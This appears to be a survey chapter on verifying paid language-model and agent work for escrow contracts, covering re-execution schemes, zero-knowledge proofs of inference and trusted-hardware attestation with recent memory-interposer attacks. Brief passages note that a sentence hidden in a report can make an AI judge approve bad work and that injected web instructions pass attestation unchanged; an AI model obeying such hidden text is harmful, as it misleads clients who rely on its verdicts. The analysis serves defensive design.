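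When correct runs give identical results, Verde can settle disputes much as Truebit does. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, the providers compare hashes to find the first operation in the model on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication. A referee then repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

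When providers dispute the result of a training job, they first have to find the training step at which their runs diverged. If they compare 20 saved checkpoints at a time, they repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100 checkpoints they repeat about 1%, but the files for an 8-billion-parameter model take up a few terabytes.

The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. Two providers running the 8-billion-parameter model with RepOps use about four times as much computing as one ordinary run. A proof that needs no challenger takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the run, according to an early 2025 estimate by Arun and colleagues. But if the same cheat controls both providers, they will agree on a false answer and the referee will never see it. The referee can't easily be a smart contract yet, because Ethereum's contracts don't support the kind of arithmetic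 that language models use. Arun and colleagues leave that problem, and the design of payments for the providers, to future work.

EigenAI, a service that relies on stakes pledged through the Ethereum-based system EigenLayer, makes runs identical with less overhead by requiring everyone to use the same hardware. Each request specifies the chip, the software versions and the seed. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, and all the outputs matched bit for bit. Their modified matrix routines ran at 95% to 98% of the usual speed. No outputs matched exactly between an H100 and an older A100. Checkers therefore need the same kind of chip as the provider, and a network with many kinds of chips has to maintain a pool of checkers for each.

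Identical hardware can also produce different results if it malfunctions. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory, so they required memory that corrects its own errors. A provider without such memory could lose its stake without having cheated.

When someone formally challenges a result in EigenAI, a committee of stakeholders re-runs the whole request instead of narrowing the dispute down to one step. The members vote on whether their output is identical to the provider's, and the result stands if at least two-thirds say it is. Otherwise the provider loses its stake. In a committee of nine, six dishonest members could approve a false result, but four could get an honest provider punished, because the other five votes fall short of two-thirds. The rules then replace the disputed output with the one most members found, which in this case would be the provider's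 own. Alves and colleagues exclude both outcomes by assuming that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of the stake.

The EigenAI paper also argues that cheating loses money if there is any reasonable chance of a challenge. That chance depends on verifiers having a reason to check, which is the problem known as the verifier's dilemma. EigenAI uses random light audits, in which a few nodes re-run a published request, possibly for a small bounty. These audits could keep the chance above zero as long as the auditors do the work, but an auditor that expects every result to be correct can save money by reporting a match without running anything.

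### Tolerance and sampling

A checker can allow for small differences between runs instead of forcing them to be identical. In *TOPLOC* (2025), whose code the company Prime Intellect has published, the provider records the largest values in the model's internal state in compressed form. The checker recalculates these values and compares them with the record. Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation, like 6.02 × 10²³. The check passes if few of the exponents (the 23) differ and the other digits (the 6.02) are close on average. The check can be faster than the original run because the checker can process the finished text all at once instead of writing one token at a time.

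The limits are hard to set. If they are too strict, honest providers with unusual chips will fail, and if they are too loose, a provider can save money by running a slightly compressed version of the model. In the $10 job example, a false alarm costs an honest provider its $10 payment and its $50 bond. If someone checks every job, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% costs the provider an average of $0.06 per job, but a rate of 5% costs it an average of $3 of its $4 profit.

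Checkers can also save money by checking only part of a run. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) lets the parties choose how confident they want to be, with a complete re-run as the most expensive option. The provider's proof is a Bloom filter, a compact record that a checker can use to test whether an intermediate result belongs to the run, though it occasionally accepts one that was never recorded. SPEX can also compare texts by meaning, so that differently worded answers can count as the same. That could be useful for language models, but it could also miss errors that matter to the client of a market report, since "grew by 8%" and "grew by 18%" are close in meaning.

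How much a sample can miss depends on how the provider cheats. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which samples parts of a model's run and demands a cryptographic proof for each, gives the chance of missing every bad part as

*q* = C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*),

where *M* is the number of parts, *b* is the number of bad ones, *s* is the number sampled, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The formula applies to any random sample, as long as the provider has committed to its results before it learns which parts the checker will choose.

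Suppose a run has 80 parts and a checker samples eight. If the provider used a cheaper model and half of the parts are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.3%. If only one part is wrong, the chance of missing it is 90%, and checking the eight sampled parts more rigorously would not lower that. One altered part near the end of the run can change the model's answer from "reject" to "approve".

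Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cheats to save computing time. If checking eight parts costs $0.60, a tenth of the cost of a full re-run, a checker with a $25 reward breaks even when 2.4% of jobs are fraudulent. Sampling is much less effective against a provider that wants a particular answer. If a false answer is worth $1,000 and there is a 10% chance of catching it, the bond has to be at least $9,000, even if someone samples every job.

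### What re-execution cannot reach

Suppose the provider of the heat-pump report used a language model that searched the web. A checker that repeats the search three days later will find different pages, and some sites show different content to different visitors. EigenAI lets a request include hashes of the documents and tool outputs that the model used, so checkers can give the model the same material if someone has kept copies. But this verifies only that the model processed those pages, so a dishonest provider could invent a page with convenient sales figures, record its hash, and run the model on it correctly. Truebit Verify has its hub make the outside calls and sign a record of the answers, so the client has to trust the hub.

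The problem is worse if the provider calls a commercial model whose owner keeps its parameters secret. Outsiders cannot re-run such a model on their own machines, so a challenger has no result to compare with the provider's.

Private data makes it hard to let anyone check the work. A client can't publish confidential sales records for strangers to re-run the analysis. EigenAI encrypts each request and its output before publication. In a dispute, committee members can decrypt them only inside trusted hardware, and only after several key holders have each released part of the key. This protects the data from the public, but outside watchers see only hashes and have no particular reason to suspect one job more than another. Alves and colleagues list the provider among the parties that can't read the data, although it runs the model on the request and encrypts the result itself. Unless the provider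 also uses trusted hardware, the client has to trust it with the records.

Re-execution also can't show whether the provider ran the right task. If the recorded prompt asks for twenty pages of filler about heat pumps, every honest checker will reproduce the same twenty pages. Even with a good prompt, a party that controls the seed can try a thousand seeds and submit the output it likes best, since any of those outputs would pass a re-run. The parties can prevent this by taking the seed from a later block's hash, as Truebit does for its forced errors.

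Alves and colleagues suggest using EigenAI for models that settle disputes, such as a judge that decides whether a deliverable is acceptable. Re-running the judge could show that nobody tampered with its verdict after the model produced it. But if the judge misreads the heat-pump report, or if a sentence hidden in the report causes it to approve the work, every re-run will give the same wrong verdict.

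## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced the output

Re-execution requires a second party with the program, its inputs and a reason to check. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider proves that a stated program produced the result. Anyone can verify the proof, and the verifier learns nothing about the secret inputs except that the statement is true. Cryptographers used such proofs to sell the solution to a puzzle before anyone could prove that a language model had been run correctly.

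### A Sudoku solution for 0.10 bitcoin

Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed the zero-knowledge contingent payment in 2011, when no proof system was practical enough for it. Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016) reports the first such payment, in which Maxwell bought the solution to a 16×16 Sudoku for 0.10 bitcoin from Sean Bowe of the Zcash cryptocurrency team.

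The buyer writes a program that checks whether a solution is correct, which is much easier than finding one. The seller encrypts the solution with a random key and sends the buyer the encrypted file, a hash of the key, and a proof that the file contains a solution the program accepts and that the hash is of the key that decrypts it. In the 2016 demonstration, the proof took about 20 seconds to create on a laptop and a few milliseconds to verify.

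The buyer then locks the payment in a Bitcoin transaction. The seller can collect it by publishing a value with the agreed hash. The only value anyone knows with that hash is the key, so the seller can't collect the payment without letting the buyer read the solution. If the seller hasn't collected it after 100 more blocks, roughly 17 hours, the buyer can take it back.

Under A402, a client may find after paying that it has bought encrypted filler. Here the buyer knows before paying that the file passes its program. The blockchain only compares a hash, so a more complicated program doesn't raise the fees.

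The method requires a program that can recognise the goods. For goods that only a person can judge, Maxwell points to Peter Todd's 2014 protocol paypub, which shows the buyer a random part of the data and unlocks the rest on payment. The client of the heat-pump report could look at three random pages out of 20. If five pages were filler, the client would have a 40% chance of seeing none of them.

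### What later work corrected

The 2016 proofs needed a setup, in which someone generates the parameters that both sides use. Whoever runs the setup can keep a secret that lets them forge proofs. Maxwell's protocol has the buyer run it, who gains nothing by forging a proof to itself. Another developer asked whether the buyer could extract information from the proof. Maxwell replied that the secrecy was "information theoretic", with a caveat about the implementation (*The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment*, 2016).

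Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues showed in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* that a dishonest buyer can choose the parameters so that the seller's proof leaks part of the solution. According to Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017), their malicious buyer program worked against Bowe and Maxwell's unmodified seller code. The attack did not invalidate Maxwell's original idea, because the fault lay in trusting the buyer with the setup.

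Fuchsbauer (2019) showed in *WI is Not Enough* that the efficient fixes from 2017 were flawed. Witness indistinguishability (WI) hides which of several valid secrets the seller used, so it doesn't by itself protect the solution to a Sudoku that has only one. Many newer proof systems avoid the problem because their setup involves no secret.

Selling a service this way raises another difficulty because the proof can itself be what the client wants to buy. If a storage company proves that it still holds a client's backup before being paid, the client already has that assurance and no reason to pay. Campanelli and colleagues proposed separate protocols for services, but *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* found that the two storage protocols could waste the seller's resources and leak information in real time.

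A provider that runs a language model for a client can keep the answer encrypted until the client pays, as can someone selling a Sudoku solution. But if the client disappears before locking its money, the provider has already paid for the run and the proof, and probably can't sell the custom answer to anyone else. An escrow that the client funds in advance avoids this, but the contract then has to verify the proof or rely on someone who does.

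### From a neural network to equations

The provider has to prove that a particular language model produced a given text from a given prompt. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. The commitment is a short fingerprint of the weights, often the root of a Merkle tree. If the provider later changes a weight, the proof fails. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm which model it belongs to.

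Proof systems use whole numbers modulo a prime, so developers convert the model's rounded fractions to integers. They also have to keep every intermediate result below the prime, because larger values wrap around. Modulo 97, for example, 100 counts as equal to 3, so a provider could swap one for the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent system whose prime is about 2.1 billion and proves that none of its equations can wrap around.

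The conversion changes the model slightly, so a client doesn't get exactly the model a commercial service runs. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the converted versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

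Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the provider prove such a sum without the verifier adding it up. Suppose the provider claims that 2, 3, 5 and 4 add up to 14. It reports the sums of the two halves, 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 4 = 9, and the verifier confirms that they total 14. These two sums define the line 5 + 4*x*, which equals 5 at *x* = 0 and 9 at *x* = 1.

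The verifier picks a random *x*, say 10, where the line reaches 45. Drawing a line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second, and taking its value at *x* = 10, turns 2 and 5 into 2 + 3 × 10 = 32, and 3 and 4 into 3 + 1 × 10 = 13. These also add up to 45, so the provider now has to prove a sum of two numbers instead of four. Another round leaves a single number, which the verifier compares with the committed data.

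A provider that claims a total of 15 has to report false halves, such as 5 and 10. The line through these values, 5 + 5*x*, equals 55 at *x* = 10, so the provider must then prove another false claim. Two different lines cross at most once, and Sable draws *x* from about 10³⁷ possibilities, so the claim almost certainly stays false until the final comparison exposes it. Like Truebit's dispute game, sumcheck needs *n* rounds for 2ⁿ items, but it doesn't need a challenger.

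Some parts of the model, such as exponentials, take many additions and multiplications to express. The parties instead agree on a table of allowed inputs and outputs for these parts, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. Sable's table has about 67 million rows. The proof counts how often each row occurs, again modulo the prime, so a false pair would count as unused if the number of times it was used equaled the prime, about 2.1 billion. A run over 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into batches smaller than the prime.

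To let anyone verify the proof later, the provider computes each "random" challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't choose a convenient challenge, because changing any earlier message changes the hash. Solberg calculates that a false statement has at most a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing Sable's interactive protocol. Nobody can raise those odds by bribing a voter or buying stake, so an attacker would do better to look for a bug in the software or tamper with the commitment or the input.

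### What the proof hides

In a typical zero-knowledge system, the proof hides the weights and all intermediate values, while the verifier knows the prompt, the answer and the model's design. The prompt and answer can also stay secret if the proof refers only to their hashes or to an encrypted file, as with the Sudoku. The provider still sees the prompt, because it has to run the model on it.

Sable uses the same techniques but isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. That doesn't matter for open models, but it rules Sable out for a company that wants to keep its model secret.

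In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to hide much more, including the model's size and structure, the provider's instructions to the model and the model's private reasoning. Observers would see only the request, the visible answer and the usage figures that commercial services already report. The prototype doesn't yet hide differences between types of model, and Song hasn't finished the proof that its fastest version is zero-knowledge.

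### Times and sizes

Proofs have become much faster since early 2025, when Arun and colleagues estimated that they take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the run itself. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model on the same chip. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI developer Anthropic that is separate from Song's. The figures for the company Attestable come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and those for zkLLM come from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

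| System | Model | Graphics chip | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2.6 | Under 200 kB |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | H100 | 111 | 19 MB |

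The systems prove different things, so these speeds can't be used to rank them. A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, the random sampling and the stopping rule. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most likely one to follow a 1,024-token passage. FlashProve can check every token of a reply, but only against a looser criterion. Attestable hasn't said which proof system it uses, so outsiders can't assess its security.

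Until recently, most systems handled only small models. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, was a common test. *zkComposer* (2026) found that zkGPT, a 2025 system, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that GPT-2 had generated in 0.095 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

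Other developers have built more general tools. ZKTorch (2025) compiles existing models into a form it can prove. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) accepts models in the common ONNX file format and was tested on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once, and needs about 7 kB per layer for models of roughly GPT-2's width.

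Memory also limits what a provider can prove. Xia and colleagues proved a training step for a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100 with 80 GB of memory, but it wouldn't fit on the 40 GB version. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried.

### Getting the proof to the contract

Verifying a proof takes much less computation than generating it. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core, and Attestable reports less than a second. But a smart contract can't accept a 135 MiB proof, and most of the other proofs in the table are also too large to be practical.

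A comment in the forum thread *ERC-8150* estimates that verifying a compact type of proof, a few hundred bytes long, on Ethereum takes 200,000 to 500,000 units of gas, the network's measure of work. At a billionth of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether, that would cost $0.60 to $1.50.

Recursion can replace a large proof with a compact one. The provider proves that the verification program accepted the large proof, and sends the contract only this second proof. Solberg has cut the hashing steps that Sable's second proof would have to cover from 17.8 million to 4.2 million, but has built only part of the system. For now, an escrow for a model of this size needs an evaluator to verify the large proof. This evaluator can't hide a false verdict as easily as one that judges quality, because anyone with the proof can check it in 19 seconds.

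### The price of proving one answer

Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents in rented computing. If proving takes 45 times as long as running the model, the answer costs about 0.14 cents to compute. A provider that sells the answer for 0.3 cents would spend 21 times that amount on the proof.

More generally, if the computing costs *c*, the client pays *P*, and proving takes *r* times as much computing as the run, the proof consumes a share of the price equal to

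*r* × *c* / *P*.

With *r* = 45, the proof costs less than 10% of the price only if the computing costs less than 0.22% of it. The $1,000 heat-pump report could meet this condition. If the provider's agent processes 2 million tokens in pieces of 4,096, the computing costs about $0.70 and the proofs about $31, or 3% of the price. Generating the proofs on one chip would take 12.5 hours. The proofs are therefore affordable for the report, but they can't verify its delivery. They might verify delivery of a single cheap answer, but they are far too expensive to use for one.

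A proof costs 45 times as much as having a checker with the weights re-run the model. It is worth the extra money mainly when the weights are secret, the input is private, or the parties can't find a checker they trust.

A provider can also prove only some of its answers. It commits to every run as it happens, and a random draw then decides which runs it has to prove. In Song's test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, proving an answer took 103 times as long as generating it, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers, which roughly doubles the total computing. As with sampled re-runs, the bond has to grow with what the provider could gain by cheating. At a 1% chance of having to prove an answer, a bond of about 10 cents deters a reseller that saves 0.1 cents by substituting a smaller model, but a false answer worth $1,000 to the provider requires a bond of $99,000.

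Song's system also samples within each answer. By default, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass every time. The system therefore catches a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but not one that makes a small change to the answer. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

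### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof may not show that the provider ran a large model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a typical proof establishes only that some secret weights, in a model of the stated design, produce the output. A provider could advertise a model with 70 billion parameters, set most of them to zero, and commit to the result. The model would cost very little to run, and every proof would still be valid. The commitment stops the provider from switching models later, but the client still needs a reason to trust the committed model. Public weights solve this problem. If the weights are secret, the client has to trust whoever published the commitment or test the model on its own questions.

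The same gap exists for other programs. *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts* (2026) proposes that agents prove their actions comply with a set of rules. It warns that a rule-checking program that ignores its rules and always answers "ALLOW" produces proofs that verify just as well as a correct program's.

A valid proof that the right model ran doesn't show that the heat-pump report's sales figures are true or that the web pages the model read were real. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) explains that a malicious agent can't prove a false statement about data it has committed to, but it can commit to false data and prove a true statement about that data.

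Some newer proofs cover an agent's tool calls. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines the proof of the model's run with separate proofs for its tools. The provider proves that a program ran, and if the tool is a website, a protocol called zkTLS proves that the data came from that site. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and verifying the proof took 0.28 seconds. Such a system prevents the provider from inventing the pages its agent read, but the pages themselves can still be wrong. Song's paper explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' results from its guarantee.

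### Services for which the proof is enough

These proofs are most clearly useful when a client pays for access to a named open model. A client that pays for answers from Qwen2.5-32B wants to know that the provider didn't substitute a smaller model, and a Sable proof shows that an answer came from the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B. At current costs, a provider could afford to prove only a sample of its answers.

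A proof is also enough when the parties have agreed to accept a model's output as final and take the risk that it is wrong. For the hotel ratings in the travel contract, a proof could show that each rating came from the agreed language model and that nobody altered it, so the parties wouldn't need to trust the computer that ran the model. A lender could use a proof to show that it scored an applicant with the same model it uses for all applicants, without revealing the model or the applicant's records.

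Contingent payments suit goods that a short program can check, such as a puzzle solution, a decryption key or the factors of a large number. For agents' everyday work, *VET Your Agent* (2025) recommends proofs mainly for local tools and small models within a larger agent. The heat-pump job includes $200 of calculations that suit such proofs. If the sales records behind them are confidential, the provider could commit to the records and prove the totals without revealing the records, but the client would still have to check that the records were genuine.

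## Trusted hardware that attests what ran, and how it was broken

Proving a language model's answer takes around 45 times as much computing as producing it. A provider can offer similar evidence with far less computing by running the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program it loaded, and the program runs at close to its normal speed. The evidence is only as reliable as the hardware's protection against its owner, and since autumn 2025 researchers have broken this protection several times with cheap equipment.

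### From a loaded program to a signed statement

The processor encrypts the environment's memory with a key that stays on the chip and keeps out other software, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. Such an environment can keep a cloud company from seeing what its customers compute (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

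Before the program starts, the hardware hashes it. The hardware puts this hash, called the measurement, in an attestation and signs the attestation with a key tied to that chip. The chip maker has certified the key, so a verifier can follow a chain of signatures from the attestation back to the maker. The verifier then compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The client has to know which measurement to expect. If it accepts a measurement from the provider without examining the program, the attestation shows only that the provider ran a program of its own choosing.

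### An attested job from build to payment

Marlin, which runs a network of such environments, describes how to connect them to ERC-8004's validation registry, where an evaluator contract can look up verdicts. Suppose the heat-pump client wants the $200 of calculations done on confidential sales records, using a program both sides have agreed on.

Both sides first compile the program with tools that produce an identical file every time, so each can calculate the expected measurement. The provider starts the program on Marlin's network, which uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Inside the enclave, the program creates a key pair and does not share the private key. Nitro issues an attestation containing the measurements, the time, the public key and a chain of certificates leading to Amazon. A contract checks the attestation and records the public key as belonging to an enclave that runs the agreed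 program.

The key is necessary because an attestation describes the program as it was when it started, not the output it produces later. The client encrypts the sales records so that only the enclave can read them. The program does the calculations, then signs a hash of the job number, the input and the output. The provider files a validation request with a hash that commits to the input and output, and a validator checks the signature and posts a pass. Marlin describes the process only as far as the registry, but an ERC-8183 evaluator contract could read the pass and release the $200.

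Checking a Nitro attestation directly in a smart contract takes about 63 million gas, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses this kind of hardware. At the prices used earlier for zero-knowledge proofs, this costs $189, nearly the whole fee for the calculations. An Intel attestation takes 4 to 5 million gas, or $12 to $15.

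Marlin reduces the cost with a separate enclave that only checks attestations. A contract verifies this enclave once and then checks only its signature, which is cheap. Spread over 1,000 jobs, the $189 comes to about 19 cents each, but a flaw in that enclave would affect all 1,000 jobs.

Unlike Intel's and AMD's systems, Nitro doesn't encrypt the memory, and it relies on Amazon's own software to keep the enclave separate from the rest of the machine. The client therefore has to trust Amazon, but the provider can't open the machine because it sits in Amazon's data centre.

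Marlin writes that the attestation proves the code "ran honestly". That is nearly all the client needs for the calculations, provided the records are genuine. It is not enough for an agent that writes market reports, because an unmodified copy of the agreed program can still write filler.

### Web proofs and TessPay

An attestation doesn't show whether the web pages the agent read were real. To show that, the provider needs a web proof, like the zkTLS proofs in zkAgent. zkTLS is named after TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

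An ordinary TLS connection leaves no such proof. The site identifies itself with a certificate, but both sides then protect their messages with shared keys. The provider could write a false reply, protect it with those keys, and show it to the client as the site's answer.

TLSNotary, an open-source tool, prevents this by giving part of the visitor's key to a third party, the notary. The provider can't complete the connection without the notary, so it can't invent a reply alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without reading it. The provider can later reveal the sales figure it downloaded while keeping its password hidden. A provider that secretly runs or bribes the notary can still forge the whole exchange. Unless the contract lists the acceptable sites, the provider can also set up a website with sales figures of its choosing and obtain a valid proof that they came from there.

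In *TessPay*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) propose a "verify-then-pay" escrow that pays on this kind of evidence. The client's money goes into a contract before the agent starts. While the agent works, TLSNotary produces receipts for the instruction that assigned the task and for the calls to the language model and outside tools. A group of validators checks these receipts. The receipts, any hardware attestation and a signed token that identifies the agent's configuration together form a proof of task execution. The contract pays when it receives a hash that matches an accepted proof. If verification fails or time runs out, the client gets a refund.

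The receipts for model calls are useful for commercial models whose owners keep the parameters secret, since others can't check those models by re-execution. A web proof can show that the owner's server returned a certain text in response to a certain prompt, but the client still has to trust that the owner ran the model it named.

How much evidence TessPay requires depends on the size of the payment.

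| Payment | Evidence | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | Usually a simple receipt from the service | In batches |
| $10 to $1,000 | A notary's record of every transaction | From an individual escrow |
| Over $1,000 | Several notaries, or a hardware attestation as well | After a longer wait, possibly with a challenge period |

The $1,000 heat-pump report falls just inside the middle tier, so one corrupt notary could forge its receipts. Because the limits apply to each payment separately, a provider that controlled a notary could also take a hundred $900 jobs, worth $90,000 in all, without triggering the stricter checks. The contract wouldn't detect this because it only compares hashes, and the validators make the real decision.

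Goenka and colleagues examine four attack scenarios but report no measurements from a working system. They also present trusted hardware as a defence against injection attacks, which seems too optimistic because an instruction hidden in a web page reaches the agent as ordinary input and leaves the program and its measurement unchanged. They leave checking the quality of the work to future research, in which they hope to compare the meaning of the output with the client's request and catch "lazy" or "hallucinated" results.

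### The attacks of autumn 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted hardware. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server and one of its memory modules. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
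| WireTap | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Under $1,000 | A key that signs false SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 servers | Under $1,000 | A key that signs false SGX and TDX attestations; secrets from AMD virtual machines |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They attribute the weakness partly to the choice to encrypt memory deterministically in current server chips, which means the same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. An observer who can't read the data can still recognise repetitions and use them to work out a secret. The older SGX for personal computers avoided this, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, compared with 1 TB for the server version.

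The most damaging secret that Chuang and colleagues extracted was an Intel key used to certify attestations. It came from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. Anyone with the key can sign an attestation for any program on any computer, even one without a protected environment. The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it came from another, and ran work on an unprotected graphics chip while appearing to use a protected one. A provider that sold a language model on attested hardware but ran it on something cheaper would be doing nearly the same thing.

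Blockchain networks that relied on attestations were vulnerable to forged ones. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers joined the test network of Secret, a privacy-focused blockchain, with a forged attestation and received the seed that protects its data. The TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at the highest trust level. On a test network, it also passed Automata's smart contract for checking attestations, which many projects use. The contract worked correctly, since the signature was valid and a contract can't detect that the signing key was stolen.

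The same survey lists Crust as one of the four networks on which the researchers demonstrated WireTap. Crust is the closest of the four to an escrow because it pays operators to store files.

### How chip makers and networks responded

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that its technology is not meant to withstand attacks of this type, and lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected by the newest attack. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption on existing chips. KU Leuven's Battering RAM researchers also attribute the flaw to the hardware's architecture.

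In fairness, the makers never claimed otherwise. They design these chips for data centres and rely on the data centre to keep intruders out, but the networks had admitted any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it was.

Most of these networks have since become more selective about which machines can join. BuilderNet is a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions. Its developer, Flashbots, replied that the researchers had attacked only a laboratory copy. BuilderNet's real operators must use approved clouds and connect from approved internet addresses. Secret now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically, but others must be on an approved list or win a vote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

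### What 2026 added

Equipment for attacking DDR5 servers got cheaper, and the attacks got harder to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device with $159 of parts that drops some writes to a server's memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The encryption doesn't catch this because the old data still decrypts correctly and nothing marks it as out of date.

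On Intel TDX, DDRop lets attackers start a virtual machine running any program they like and give it the measurement of a trusted one. The chip then issues a valid attestation for the wrong program, so the attackers don't need to steal a key. DDRop works with the memory at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow it down, which might have made them easier to detect. The attack needs one short visit to the machine. It can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers.

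Other attacks use only software and need no physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The chip has a different key for each firmware version, so an attacker with the root secret can make an unpatched machine appear patched, even to a contract that requires the latest firmware. *Mior* (2026) lets whoever controls the host machine forge valid SEV-SNP attestations or read and change a protected virtual machine's memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported it in November alongside Skyfall, another attack that exposes data on the same AMD system.

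A client can also verify a genuine machine and then send its data to the wrong one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to a TLS connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection. The client of the attested calculations could expose its confidential sales records this way, even if the provider delivered correct totals.

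*TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix isn't realistic, noting that the consumer version of Intel's SGX resisted this class of attack but that Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

### When the provider owns the machine

Cloud customers use trusted hardware to protect themselves from companies like Amazon and Google, which have guarded data centers, reputations to protect and little reason to cheat on one customer's job. A provider in an agent escrow may be an anonymous person with a server at home, who can tamper with the machine for as long as they like and gets paid if a forged attestation is accepted.

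The $10 job from the discussion of re-execution costs $6 to run honestly and $0.10 to fake, so a forged attestation saves the provider $5.90. At $5.90 per job, $159 of parts pays for itself after 27 jobs, and a $1,000 setup after 170. If a particular false answer is worth $1,000 to the provider, either one pays for itself in a single job.

A bond doesn't help much unless someone can discover the forgery. If the chance of discovery is 1%, deterring fraud on the $10 job takes a bond of about $580. The forgery has a valid signature, so someone usually has to run the program again to discover it. Clients use trusted hardware largely because they can't arrange a rerun, for example when the data or the model is secret, and a forgery is least likely to be discovered in those cases.

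The same weakness affects escrows that use attestations for only part of their evidence. RAILS gave full weight to the test log in Acme's software job because it came from trusted hardware. If the coding agent's owner ran that server, the owner could have invented the log. The Airlock, which relies on attestation to show the parties which version is running, is also unsafe if the travel agency runs it.

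One remedy is to require evidence of where the machine is. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that an attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a data-centre company signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it, and the verifier checks that the machine's identifier matches the one in the attestation. A dishonest company could still move the machine, and the endorsement would remain valid until it expired or the company updated its records. An employee with a DDRop device could attack the machine without moving it.

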